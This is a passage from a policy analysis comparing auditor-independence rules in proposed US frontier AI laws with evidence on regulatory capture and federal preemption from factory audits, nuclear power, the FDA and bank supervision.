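Under Illinois's SB 315, companies hire and pay their own auditors, much as they did in Gujarat before the experiment. Bullock expects a "race to the bottom", in which auditors compete to give AI companies the least trouble. The main deterrent to hiring the most lenient auditor would be the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit after something went wrong. SB 315 forbids tying the auditor's pay to the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to give the company a favorable one.

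The Great American AI Act draft would have CAISI license auditors and write rules on their conflicts of interest and funding. Bullock considers this a major improvement, because an agency could keep out an auditor that always approved its clients. He also warns that the draft might not require a developer to fix what an auditor found, although it would penalize the developer for failing to hire an auditor or refusing access to records.

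Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a large developer's annual audit would follow rules much like those in Illinois. A very large developer would also need an independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether its safeguards were good enough. Under the bill text on Trahan's website, safeguards are good enough if they reduce catastrophic risk to the point where a model's expected benefits outweigh it.

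An IVO would need a license from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. To get one, it would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its testing methods for approval. It would also have to report where its money came from.

The revision that Trahan summarized in November adds assignment by government, which would take the choice of auditor away from the developer.

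| | Illinois SB 315 | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026: annual auditor | FRONTIER Act, July 2026: IVO | Trahan's revision, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Developer | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Government |
| Who pays | Developer; pay can't depend on the result | Developer, subject to CAISI's conflict-of-interest rules | Developer; pay can't depend on the result | Developer, by implication; section 5 has no rule on payment | For the full text to settle |
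| Who licenses | Nobody | CAISI | Nobody | Under Secretary of Commerce | For the full text to settle |
| Who can dismiss | Developer, by hiring another auditor | Developer, unless CAISI's rules limit this | Developer, by hiring another auditor | Developer; section 5 has no rule against it | For the full text to settle |

The rules for dismissing an IVO can matter as much as the rules for choosing one. Suppose an IVO reports on March 1 that a developer's safeguards against misuse are inadequate. Under the July bill, the government receives the report at the same time as the developer, so the developer can't withhold it. By March 15 the developer must tell the IVO what it plans to do. The IVO then has a week to say whether the plan is adequate, and by March 31 the developer must send that opinion to the government and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

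The next report is due by September. Section 5 does not prevent the developer from replacing the IVO before then with one it expects to be more agreeable, and other IVOs would notice if it did. The Under Secretary could close this gap through the conflict-of-interest rules, for example by requiring approval for any dismissal, or Congress could write that requirement into the bill.

### Which protections the evidence supports

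The Gujarat results support having someone other than the company choose and pay the auditor. The government could assign auditors, and the Commerce Department could pay them from a fee charged to developers. The July bill already includes a similar fee, which large developers would pay to cover the cost of registering them.

The evidence from Gujarat also supports repeat checks. The July bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. This power is useful, but an official may hesitate to use it for fear of offending a powerful company. If the law required repeat checks on a random sample of findings, nobody would have to single out a developer, and an IVO would not know which of its findings would be checked again.

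After the 737 MAX's first safety review, a change made MCAS much more dangerous, and the people responsible for approving the system didn't know. The July bill addresses this problem by requiring an IVO to tell the government within seven days of concluding that new abilities or other changes in a model have invalidated an earlier favorable finding. An IVO can also demand unredacted records and interviews with staff, and it must report any serious limit on its access. Its reports go straight to the government, whereas much of what the FAA learned about MCAS went through Boeing first.

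None of this helps if the government can't understand the reports or won't act on them. The July bill requires a developer to respond to an IVO's recommendations but doesn't clearly require it to carry them out. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A serious weakness that fell short of an emergency might appear in one report after another, as Boeing's production problems did.

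Because the bill shields IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, a careless IVO mainly risks losing its license. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, praises this approach for judging verifiers by how well their work holds up in practice and letting them improve their methods.

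Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, also calls for a "competitive market of independent verifiers" that answer for real-world outcomes (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *What They're Saying*). The effect of competition depends on who the customer is. In Gujarat, auditors competed for the business of factories that wanted a passing grade. If the government chose or paid the verifiers, they would have more reason to compete on the quality of their work.

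### How AI differs from factories and aircraft

Gujarat could assign auditors at random because it had enough of them. Very few people can assess a frontier model well, and many of them have worked for a developer or depend on one for access to its models. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach only because OpenAI let them, and OpenAI limited what they could examine.

Suppose six developers each need an independent verification organization (IVO), and the government has licensed three, each with room for two clients. If a developer has recently funded one of the three, the government can choose only between the other two, and once those are full it has no choice left. The IVOs would also know that the government couldn't easily revoke a license, because doing so would leave two developers without a verifier.

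A shortage also makes the independence rule hard to apply. Excluding everyone who recently worked for a frontier developer may rule out most of the qualified applicants, but without any exclusions, auditors may be assessing former colleagues they hope to work with again. The July bill lets an IVO hire specialist subcontractors, which would help it cover more subjects, but the same conflict-of-interest rules apply to them. Section 7 would not relieve a shortage, but it would reveal one by requiring the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report each year on how many IVOs exist, how much work they can take on and what threatens their independence.

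The most practical response is to start with partly random assignment. The government could exclude firms with a conflict, choose at random among the rest when more than one remains, and make each appointment last several years so that the developer can't replace a critical auditor. Public money for training would gradually enlarge the pool of evaluators. Government staff could fill some of the gaps, though they come from the same small group of experts. Independent monitors for AI labs are another way to get outsiders into the companies, and California's proposals from November 2026 include them, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.

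An AI auditor's work is also harder to check. In Gujarat, an engineer could take another sample from the same chimney and compare the two numbers. A second evaluator can repeat some tests of an AI model, such as one for whether it helps with a particular kind of cyberattack. But an IVO would have to decide whether a model's benefits outweigh a small chance of disaster, and two honest experts could disagree widely about that. Catastrophes are also rare, so a careless IVO might go years without an obvious failure. The government would need to judge IVOs partly on smaller failures, such as when outsiders break safeguards that an IVO called adequate.

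Assignment also gives more power to the office that makes the assignments, and that office may not be independent. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July bill never mentions CAISI and gives nearly all the work to the new Under Secretary. The essay also expresses doubt that a new office will improve on CAISI, which has lost senior staff. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the testing center, by then renamed CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

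An administration could assign a lenient verifier to a developer it favored and a strict one to a company it wanted to punish. A random draw from a published list would be harder to manipulate, even if the list were short.

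## Federal safety regulators that displace state law: nuclear power and medical products

States tried to regulate nuclear plants and medical devices, and federal law displaced much of what they did. These cases are better evidence about preemption than the FAA's record, because states never had much say over aircraft design. Critics have since accused the federal agencies that regulate nuclear power and medical products of serving the companies they license, and also of being so cautious that useful products never reach the public.

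### The Atomic Energy Commission and the states

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946. In 1954 Congress let private companies own and run reactors, and the AEC then had to encourage the new industry while deciding whether its plants were safe. By the early 1970s some government experts doubted the emergency cooling systems the AEC had accepted. Critics argued that the AEC could not fairly judge an industry it had spent years building up. A 1974 law abolished the AEC and gave licensing and safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

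The split gave states no role in reactor safety. In 1959 the AEC had told Congress that the technical questions were too complex for any state to handle in the near future. A state could take over regulating some less dangerous materials by agreement with the federal agency, but had no say in a reactor's construction or operation.

States kept their power over the economics of electricity, which was enough to let them block new nuclear plants. In 1976 California barred new plants until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of their most radioactive waste. Two utilities sued. In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court held that only the federal government could regulate radiation safety, but that states could decide whether they needed a plant and what its customers should pay. California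 argued that without a disposal site, storage pools might fill up and force expensive reactors to close. The Court accepted this economic explanation and upheld the law.

California could therefore block every new reactor in the state, but it couldn't order the owner of an existing one to add a safety valve. A moratorium with the same effect would have been invalid if the state had given fear of radiation as its reason.

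### Silkwood and damages for radiation injuries

In November 1974, plutonium from a Kerr-McGee fuel plant in Oklahoma contaminated Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst there, on three successive days. Inspectors also found plutonium in her apartment. She died that month in a car crash that the Supreme Court described as unrelated, and her father sued Kerr-McGee under state law for the contamination.

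Federal investigators had found only one violation in the incident, a failure to record the dates of two urine samples. The jury also heard evidence that the company had broken other federal rules. It found the company negligent and awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984), Kerr-McGee argued that a state punishing a nuclear plant was regulating its safety, which only the federal government could do. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. Congress had given injured people no federal remedy, and the Court found it hard to believe that Congress had also taken away their state remedy without saying so. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 supported this conclusion, because Congress had designed it on the assumption that victims could sue under state law. Under the act, the government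 could require plant operators to buy up to $60 million in insurance and would itself cover the next $500 million, and recovery was capped at the total.

The majority admitted a "tension" between exclusive federal regulation and state damages but said Congress had accepted it. Justice Harry Blackmun objected in dissent that Congress had excluded the states because they lacked expertise, and that a jury could now punish a company for ignoring whatever precautions the jury considered adequate.

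Later law moved partway toward Blackmun's position. Congress amended the Price-Anderson Act in 1988, and several federal appeals courts have since held that federal radiation limits define a plant's duty of care in these suits. A company that stays within the limits will usually win. Companies can still be held liable for violating federal rules, but the suits are less useful when the rules themselves are too weak.

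### The hole at Davis-Besse

In August 2001 the NRC asked the owners of certain reactors to check for cracks in the tubes that pass through the reactor vessel's lid. Owners had to inspect by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until it refueled the reactor at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but on November 29 they agreed to let it run until February 16, 2002.

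On March 7, during the shutdown, the company discovered a pineapple-sized hole in the lid. Leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, probably over several years. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained, and it was bulging and showed signs of cracking. If the lining had given way and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

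The NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, made five findings criticizing the delay. The commission's chairman answered each one in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (Meserve, 2003).

| Inspector General's finding | Commission's reply |
|---|---|
| A wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown was a large part of the reason for the delay | Staff agreed to the delay only after deciding unanimously that it posed no significant safety concern |
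| The December 31 deadline had no scientific basis, so staff struggled to defend it | The NRC had always allowed owners to justify a later date |
| The NRC seemed to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, when it should have asked whether it had reasonable assurance of safety | The Inspector General gave no basis for this, and the NRC does not require absolute proof |
| The official in charge of reactors said he never meant to issue the shutdown order because he lacked a legal basis, although the agency's lawyers had agreed to it | No senior staff member recalled him raising such doubts, and the NRC would have issued the order if necessary |
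| Staff did not fully understand the precautions FirstEnergy offered and did not document their reasons for accepting them | Partly correct; staff should have documented the decision earlier |

Meserve also objected that critics were judging the decision in hindsight. The cracks were within the range that NRC staff had predicted, and the officials who approved the delay did not know about the hole. But GAO found that NRC inspectors at the plant had seen acid deposits on the lid and clogged air monitors without realizing what they meant. The agency had rated FirstEnergy a "good performer" and so inspected it less. It also underestimated the risk of waiting, and even its low estimate exceeded the level it normally accepted.

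FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted in 2006 that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the condition of the lid, and it paid $28 million. As with Boeing, the regulator missed part of the problem because company employees deceived it.

Davis-Besse is a plausible but unproven case of weak capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. The decision favored the company. The Inspector General traced it partly to the NRC's formal goal of reducing "unnecessary regulatory burden", and Senator Pete Domenici later wrote that in 1998 he had threatened to cut the agency's budget by a third unless it changed its approach. Weingast's theory would predict this kind of pressure through Congress. But the goal is defensible, since paperwork that does nothing for safety wastes money, and nobody has shown that the industry caused this particular decision.

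Preemption made the NRC's hesitation more dangerous, because Ohio had no authority to order the inspection. But the state would not necessarily have used that authority better. In 2019 its legislature voted to make electricity customers subsidize Davis-Besse and a second nuclear plant. FirstEnergy and some Ohio legislators were later implicated in a bribery scandal over the plants, as RadWaste Monitor reported.

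### The charge that the NRC is too cautious

Supporters of nuclear power make nearly the opposite complaint. In Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, President Trump wrote that the United States had authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but that only two of those authorized since had begun commercial operation. He accused the NRC of guarding against remote risks while ignoring the harm of doing without nuclear power, and of profiting from delay by charging applicants by the hour for its reviews.

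Regulation is only one explanation for these numbers. Utilities began canceling reactors in the 1970s as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became more expensive. The two recent reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost more than $30 billion in total, and much of the overrun came from construction problems after the NRC had licensed them. The reactor company NuScale said it spent over $500 million preparing its first design for NRC approval, which supports the critics' case. The NRC approved the design, but NuScale's first planned project was canceled in 2023 because too few utilities wanted the power at the expected price.

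The critics have a good point about incentives. People blame the NRC if a reactor melts down, but hardly anyone blames it for the deaths from air pollution when a utility burns coal for thirty years because a reactor license would have taken too long. Separating promotion from regulation in 1974 gave the NRC a clearer job but little reason to care whether new plants get built.

Congress responded with the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, which told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear power, lowered fees for developers of advanced reactors, and set deadlines for some applications. Trump's order goes further by requiring a final decision on a new reactor within 18 months, telling the NRC to reconsider its assumption that even tiny doses of radiation carry some risk, and calling for staff cuts. The NRC had until November 2026 to complete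 the new rules. When federal funding lapsed and the agency stopped normal operations, it kept working on tasks from the order, according to a notice on the NRC's web page *Petition Related Documents for 2002*.

Neither change makes the NRC a promoter of nuclear power in the way the AEC was. A companion order comes closer to the old arrangement by directing the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, to authorize some test reactors without an NRC license.

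### Company fees and review deadlines at the FDA

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had review deadlines for much longer. In the 1980s companies and patients complained that the FDA took years to approve new drugs, partly because it had too few reviewers. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that fund more reviewers, and in return the FDA promises to decide most applications by a target date. The usual target is now ten months for a standard application and six for a priority one. The fee for a new drug application that includes clinical data is more than $4 million.

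Company fees have recently supplied a little under half of the FDA's budget and about two-thirds of its spending on human drugs. A company pays the same whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the fee does not directly reward approval. The industry's influence comes from the renewal process. The fee law expires every five years, next in September 2027, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the companies. In the program's first decade, the FDA could spend the fees on reviewing new drugs but not on monitoring drugs already on sale for harm.

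In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched up in the two months before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, drugs approved in those months had about five and a half times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and more than four times the odds of later receiving a "black box", the FDA's most serious warning.

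These estimates are imprecise because companies withdraw few drugs. For withdrawals, the true ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to 28. Drugs with difficult safety questions may also take longer to review, so they end up near the deadline even if nobody rushes. FDA staff disputed some of the data in a letter to the journal. Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2012 study, which makes a fluke less likely.

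If the deadlines did cause the problem, removing the fees wouldn't solve it, because reviewers would face the same time pressure whether drug companies or taxpayers paid their salaries. The same problem could arise at the NRC, whose new 18-month limit would apply however the agency was funded.

### Carpenter's case for reputation

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter, who later edited the book on capture with Moss, argues that the FDA's concern for its reputation explains its behavior better than capture does. He says its officials care above all about how scientists, doctors, patients, politicians and companies see the agency, because its power depends on their belief that it is competent and protects the public.

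Much of the FDA's reputation comes from reviewer Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. At the time, a drug application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency acted, and the government had to prove that a drug was harmful to keep it off the market. In 1962 Congress required manufacturers to prove that their drugs were safe and effective.

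Concern for its reputation can explain both the FDA's caution and its occasional haste. Officials fear approving a drug like thalidomide, because the victims would be visible and the FDA would be blamed. They usually have less to fear from delay. But in the late 1980s, AIDS activists drew public attention to the patients waiting for drugs, and the FDA sped up its approval process.

Carpenter also showed with a 2004 mathematical model that an agency can appear captured when it isn't. If regulators know more about companies that have submitted many drugs before, they can approve those companies' new drugs sooner. Large, established companies then get faster decisions, as Stigler would expect, even if they have no political influence.

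This explanation is weak because it can fit almost any decision after the fact. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, after its outside advisers had overwhelmingly found the evidence of benefit inadequate. A desire to protect the agency's reputation with desperate patients could explain the approval. Congressional investigators described unusually close cooperation between FDA staff and Biogen, the manufacturer. Both accounts could be true, and an agency that depends on a company's good opinion is easier for that company to influence.

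The FRONTIER Act would put its new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business. The arrangement is less extreme than the AEC's, since the new Under Secretary would not be responsible for building up the AI industry. But a Commerce Secretary who promotes American AI abroad might also have to decide whether to suspend a leading American model. An independent agency would avoid that conflict, but it could become too cautious, as critics say the NRC is.

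### Suits over medical devices

Until 1976 the federal government did not review most medical devices before sale, and states began to do it instead, including California, which required approval from 1970. Then the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that about 2.2 million American women used, caused serious infections and deaths. Congress gave the FDA power over devices in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which also barred states from imposing any safety "requirement" that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The FDA can exempt a state rule from this ban.

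The Supreme Court did not settle what this meant for many injured patients until *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). A balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart treatment. His doctor had used it on a type of blockage the label warned against and inflated it past its rated pressure. Riegel and his wife sued the manufacturer, claiming among other things that the design and label were unsafe. The Court ruled eight to one that the 1976 law barred such claims, because a jury's verdict enforces a state "requirement" just as a regulation does.

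Justice Antonin Scalia argued that juries are less able than the FDA to make this choice because they see the patient a device injured but not the patients it saved, and so may demand a safer design that works less well. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to displace state approval systems like California's. She saw no sign that it also meant to deny compensation to injured patients, for whom it had created no federal remedy.

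The ruling has two limits. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke a federal rule and state law imposes the same duty. The ruling also covers only devices that have gone through the FDA's full review, which takes the agency an average of 1,200 hours. In 2005 the FDA approved 32 devices after full review and cleared 3,148 others because they were "substantially equivalent" to devices already on sale. The Court had ruled in 1996 that this quicker check, which concerns similarity more than safety, does not block negligence suits.

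### Suits over drugs

A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court reached the opposite result for drugs. Diana Levine had lost an arm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug, by a risky method called IV push. The FDA-approved label warned of the danger but did not forbid the method. A Vermont jury found the warning inadequate, and the Court held that the FDA's approval did not protect the manufacturer from that finding.

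The Supreme Court ruled six to three in Wyeth v. Levine that FDA approval of Phenergan's label did not preempt Levine's state-law claim. Congress had never written a preemption clause for prescription drugs like the one for medical devices. FDA rules also let a manufacturer strengthen a warning without waiting for approval, so Wyeth could have obeyed both federal and state law. Levine presented evidence of at least 20 earlier cases in which a Phenergan injection led to gangrene and an amputation.

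The FDA had tried to preempt state law where Congress had not. In 2006 it declared in the preamble to a regulation that its labeling rules were both a "floor" and a "ceiling". For decades it had told the public that states could add to its rules, and in 2000 it had said this regulation would not preempt state law. The Court gave the new position no weight, partly because the agency had reversed itself without letting the states comment. A congressional staff report cited in the *Wyeth* opinion found that the agency's lawyers had ignored objections from its scientists.

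This episode is the clearest example in either industry of the danger Carpenter and Moss associate with preemption. Congress didn't have to vote to take away patients' right to sue, and the change suited the manufacturers. PhRMA, the drug industry's association, argued in its brief in the case that lawsuits undermined the FDA and encouraged warnings without a scientific basis. The industry's support for the change doesn't prove that it caused it, and some officials may have agreed with its argument. Justice Stephen Breyer noted that a specific, properly issued FDA regulation might still preempt state suits.

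Whether patients can sue also depends on who controls the label. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court barred similar suits against makers of generic drugs. Federal law requires a generic to carry the same label as the brand-name drug, so its manufacturer can't strengthen a warning on its own. Two patients with the same injury from the same drug can therefore have different rights to sue, depending on whether the pharmacist gave them the brand-name or generic version.

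### What damages suits add to regulation

In *Wyeth*, the Court said that lawsuits "uncover unknown drug hazards". It pointed out that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that manufacturers knew more about their products than the agency did. For example, in 2008 the researchers Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal used documents from lawsuits over Vioxx, a painkiller Merck withdrew in 2004, to show that Merck had found significantly more deaths among patients taking the drug in two trials and had not promptly given that analysis to the FDA. This might never have become known without the lawsuits, although it emerged too late to protect Vioxx patients.

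By the mid-1980s, lawsuits over childhood vaccines had driven several manufacturers out of the market and raised prices sharply. Congress responded in 1986 by restricting suits against manufacturers and creating a fund that compensates injured children without requiring proof of fault. If lawmakers want to protect an industry from juries, this approach is fairer than *Riegel*, which left some patients with no remedy.

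For AI, the savings clause in a preemption statute could decide which of these paths the country takes. The July version of the FRONTIER Act displaces certain state "obligations" on developers but preserves generally applicable law. Without that exception, a court following *Riegel* might treat a negligence suit over a missing safety audit as an attempt to impose a state obligation. If Congress adopted FDA-style licensing for AI models and required developers to get permission before changing their safeguards, developers could also argue, like the makers of generic drugs, that federal law kept them from making the changes a jury thought necessary.

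Lawsuits are least useful for the disasters that the frontier laws mainly address. A developer with $500 million in revenue probably couldn't pay for a catastrophe that caused $20 billion in damage, so the threat of a verdict that large would deter it little more than the threat of bankruptcy would. For nuclear power, Congress dealt with this problem by combining safety rules that apply before an accident with required insurance, government money and a limit on liability.

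## Whether one federal regulator is easier to capture than many states

If Congress moved authority over frontier AI from California, New York and Illinois to one federal office, developers would have one regulator to influence instead of three. That could make it easier for them to control the rules, because they would have fewer officials to persuade, or harder, if federal officials are better at resisting pressure. Banking is a better test of this than nuclear power or medical devices, where federal law left the states too little authority for a fair comparison. State and federal agencies have regulated banking side by side since 1863, and researchers have measured which of them is stricter.

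### Why the number and level of regulators might matter

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) argues for having several regulators. It assumes that regulators are self-interested and may make secret deals with a company, for example by hiding what they know about it in return for a favor. A single regulator who knows everything about the company can offer to hide all of it, but if two regulators each know only part, neither can make that offer. Splitting the work leaves each regulator with less power to abuse, so the public can be better off even if no official becomes more honest.

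The state frontier laws have a little of this effect. A developer that persuaded a California official to ignore a serious incident would still have to report it to New York and Illinois. But the theory concerns regulators who divide up the tasks, whereas the three states mostly perform the same ones.

The level of government may matter as well as the number of regulators. In Federalist No. 10, James Madison argued that a powerful interest can take over a small community more easily than a large nation. Bardhan and Mookherjee (2000), in *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels*, tested this argument with a model of elections in which informed voters choose a party for its policies, while campaign advertising sways uninformed voters. A lobby of rich citizens pays for the advertising and favors the party whose policies suit it. The more uninformed voters there are, the more the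 parties cater to the lobby.

Local and national governments would be equally captured if districts were identical and voters and lobbies behaved the same way at both levels. Local government becomes easier to capture if voters pay more attention to national politics or, as Madison argued, if lobbies have trouble organizing nationwide. The same is true if each district is safe for one party while national elections are close, because a lobby can back the likely winner in each district.

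Other differences can make local government harder to capture. If local elections are less predictable than national ones, the lobby gains less from backing a local candidate. In a national campaign, parties can also move the lobby's money to the districts where advertising sways the most voters, so each dollar buys more influence. Bardhan and Mookherjee conclude that one can't tell from theory alone which level is easier to capture.

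Their conditions have mixed implications for AI. Madison's point about organizing has little force, because a handful of developers can coordinate as easily in Washington as in Sacramento. But by this model California is easier to capture, because Democrats dominate its elections while control of Congress changes often.

### The cost of winning over one regulator or several

Suppose a safety rule costs a developer $50 million a year, while winning over a state regulator, through lobbying and other means, costs $20 million a year, and winning over a federal regulator costs $40 million a year because more people are watching.

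| Arrangement | Cost of escaping the rule | Worth it to save $50 million? |
|---|---|---|
| One federal regulator, with a federal ceiling | $40 million | Yes |
| Three states, and the strictest rule governs | $60 million | No |
| Three states, and the developer chooses one | $20 million | Yes |
| Federal floor, with three states free to add rules | $100 million | No |

When a developer sells one model nationwide and can't easily make a different version for each state, it has to follow the strictest state's rule. If three states had their own rules and winning over each state cost $20 million, spending $40 million on two of them would gain the developer nothing, because it would still have to satisfy the third. Each additional state with its own rule would add $20 million to the total cost.

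The result reverses if the developer can choose its regulator, because it then needs only one lenient state, and each additional state is another chance to find one. In that case, a single federal regulator would be the better protection.

The example leaves out two things that weaken the case for many states. First, developers can share the cost. If six companies split the $60 million, each would pay $10 million, so having three regulators protects the public less when the whole industry wants the same change. Second, a large developer might want a stricter rule that burdens smaller rivals. If the strictest rule governs, the developer needs to win over only one state, for $20 million. Having many states therefore makes it easier for companies to use the rules against competitors, even though it makes the rules harder to weaken.

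### State and federal examiners at the same banks

American banks can choose their regulator. A bank can get a charter, or license, from either the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which is part of the Treasury Department, or a state. If a state charters the bank, the state supervises it together with either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). In September 2005, there were 1,846 federally chartered and 5,695 state-chartered banks, according to GAO's *OCC Preemption Rules* (2006).

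This choice makes it hard to compare regulators, because a lenient one may attract weak banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; final version 2014) avoids this problem by studying state-chartered banks that state and federal examiners inspect in turn. Many such banks have been inspected this way since the mid-1990s, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both sets of examiners apply the same rules and rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5. The schedule is fixed in advance, so federal examiners are not especially likely to arrive when a bank is in trouble.

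The study found that state examiners were consistently more lenient than federal examiners in these ratings from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, which often partly reversed federal downgrades. After federal inspections, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital against losses, but their lending did not grow more slowly.

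Leniency seems to have done harm. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures. When the past gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger, the bank was about 40% more likely to end up in severe distress. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove leniency caused the trouble.

The state examiners' leniency may have had causes other than capture by the banks. The local economy was the best predictor of how lenient they were. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between its examiners' ratings and the federal ones was about 50% wider, perhaps because state officials feared that tough ratings would reduce local jobs and lending. Examiners were less lenient in states that spent more on training or had more experienced examiners.

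The study found no link between leniency and several measures of corruption in a state. States whose examiners often moved to financial companies were stricter, the opposite of what we would expect if examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. This is only moderately good evidence against capture, because the researchers took the job moves from online résumés, and a high rate of moves may simply mean that a state had able examiners. In their 2012 working paper, Agarwal and colleagues had said capture explained some of the differences between states.

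Alternating between state and federal examiners also weakened supervision overall. Before the rotation began, both oversaw these banks in every period. After it began, the banks' ratings became more lenient relative to those of similar federally chartered banks. A second regulator is useful when a bank must satisfy both, but much less useful when it replaces the stricter one half the time.

These results concern the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, which don't charge banks for inspections. The OCC does charge the banks it supervises. When the researchers compared all banks and allowed for differences among them, the OCC was not detectably stricter than the states. They drew no conclusion from this because banks choose whether the OCC regulates them.

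### How the OCC displaced state mortgage laws

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) receives no money from Congress and is funded by fees from the banks it charters. State regulators also depend on fees, so when a large bank changes its charter, its old regulator loses revenue to its new one. This gives the OCC a reason to make its charter attractive, which it can do by freeing its banks from state law.

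In 1999 North Carolina passed the first comprehensive state law against predatory lending. By January 2007, 20 states and the District of Columbia had strong laws of this kind. Many restricted prepayment penalties, which charge borrowers for paying off a loan early and can trap them in an expensive loan. Some required lenders to check that a borrower could afford the loan.

In January 2004 the OCC adopted a rule that exempted national banks and their subsidiaries from most state laws on mortgage lending. Supporters argued that banks operating nationwide needed uniform rules. The OCC also pointed out that its rule barred national banks from unfair or deceptive practices, and that it had already taken action against banks that engaged in them. But federal mortgage law was much less restrictive than many of the state laws the rule displaced.

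Some lawyers welcomed preemption's effect on competition between regulators. Miller, in *OCC Preemption*, generally disliked federal preemption but supported it for national banks because he thought it would increase this competition. Competition can help the public if it leads regulators to drop pointless rules, but it harms the public if they drop useful ones, a danger Federal Reserve chairman Arthur Burns warned about in 1974.

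#### What happened to the loans

*The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010), the report behind a 2012 journal article by the same researchers, studied about 1.1 million mortgages made between 2002 and 2006. It compared national banks, which an OCC rule exempted from state law, with independent mortgage companies, which still had to follow state law, before and after the rule and in states with and without strong laws. It counted a loan as defaulting if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008.

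Before the rule, national banks' fixed-rate refinancing loans had 35% lower odds of default in states with strong laws than in other states. Afterward, the difference shrank to 14%. After accounting for changes at the independent companies, Ding and colleagues estimated that preemption raised the odds of default on these loans by about 20%.

The study found almost no effect on adjustable-rate refinancing loans and none on home purchase loans. The second result makes some sense, because the state laws were generally weaker on home purchases and North Carolina's covered only refinancing. The first is harder to explain, since adjustable-rate refinancing loans defaulted more than twice as often as fixed-rate ones. The study supports a narrower claim about preemption, not the claim that it caused the foreclosure crisis.

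The sample covered only riskier loans that lenders had sold to investors and that were still active in December 2006, so it missed borrowers who had already defaulted or refinanced. A program for state attorneys general at Columbia Law School funded the study, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *New Study Finds that Preemption Resulted in More Defaults and Riskier Lending* (2010). The attorneys general had an interest in the result because the OCC's rule had reduced their power.

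Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2015), in *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*, used a larger sample of almost 7 million loans. They compared national banks with other lenders in the same county and month, so that a local housing boom would affect both groups. After the rule, national banks in states with strong laws became about 14 percentage points more likely than other lenders to include a prepayment penalty, a large change given that only about 30% of all the loans had one. The national banks also began lending to people with lower credit scores.

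Competing lenders changed their behavior too, although state law still applied to them. Where national banks had a large share of the market, other lenders offered more loans with risky features that state law didn't restrict, such as a period of interest-only payments. Their loans there also became about 3.5% more likely to default. Preemption for some lenders thus appears to have lowered standards among the rest. The published version, *Partial deregulation and competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019), reports the same pattern of more prepayment penalties at national banks and riskier loans from their competitors.

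This study also covers only loans that lenders sold to investors and can't show how large the prepayment penalties were. The 2015 draft estimates that the direct effect on national banks explains about 10% of the rise in predatory loan features. Most of the rise had other causes, such as the boom in selling mortgages to investors.

#### Whether banks had captured the OCC

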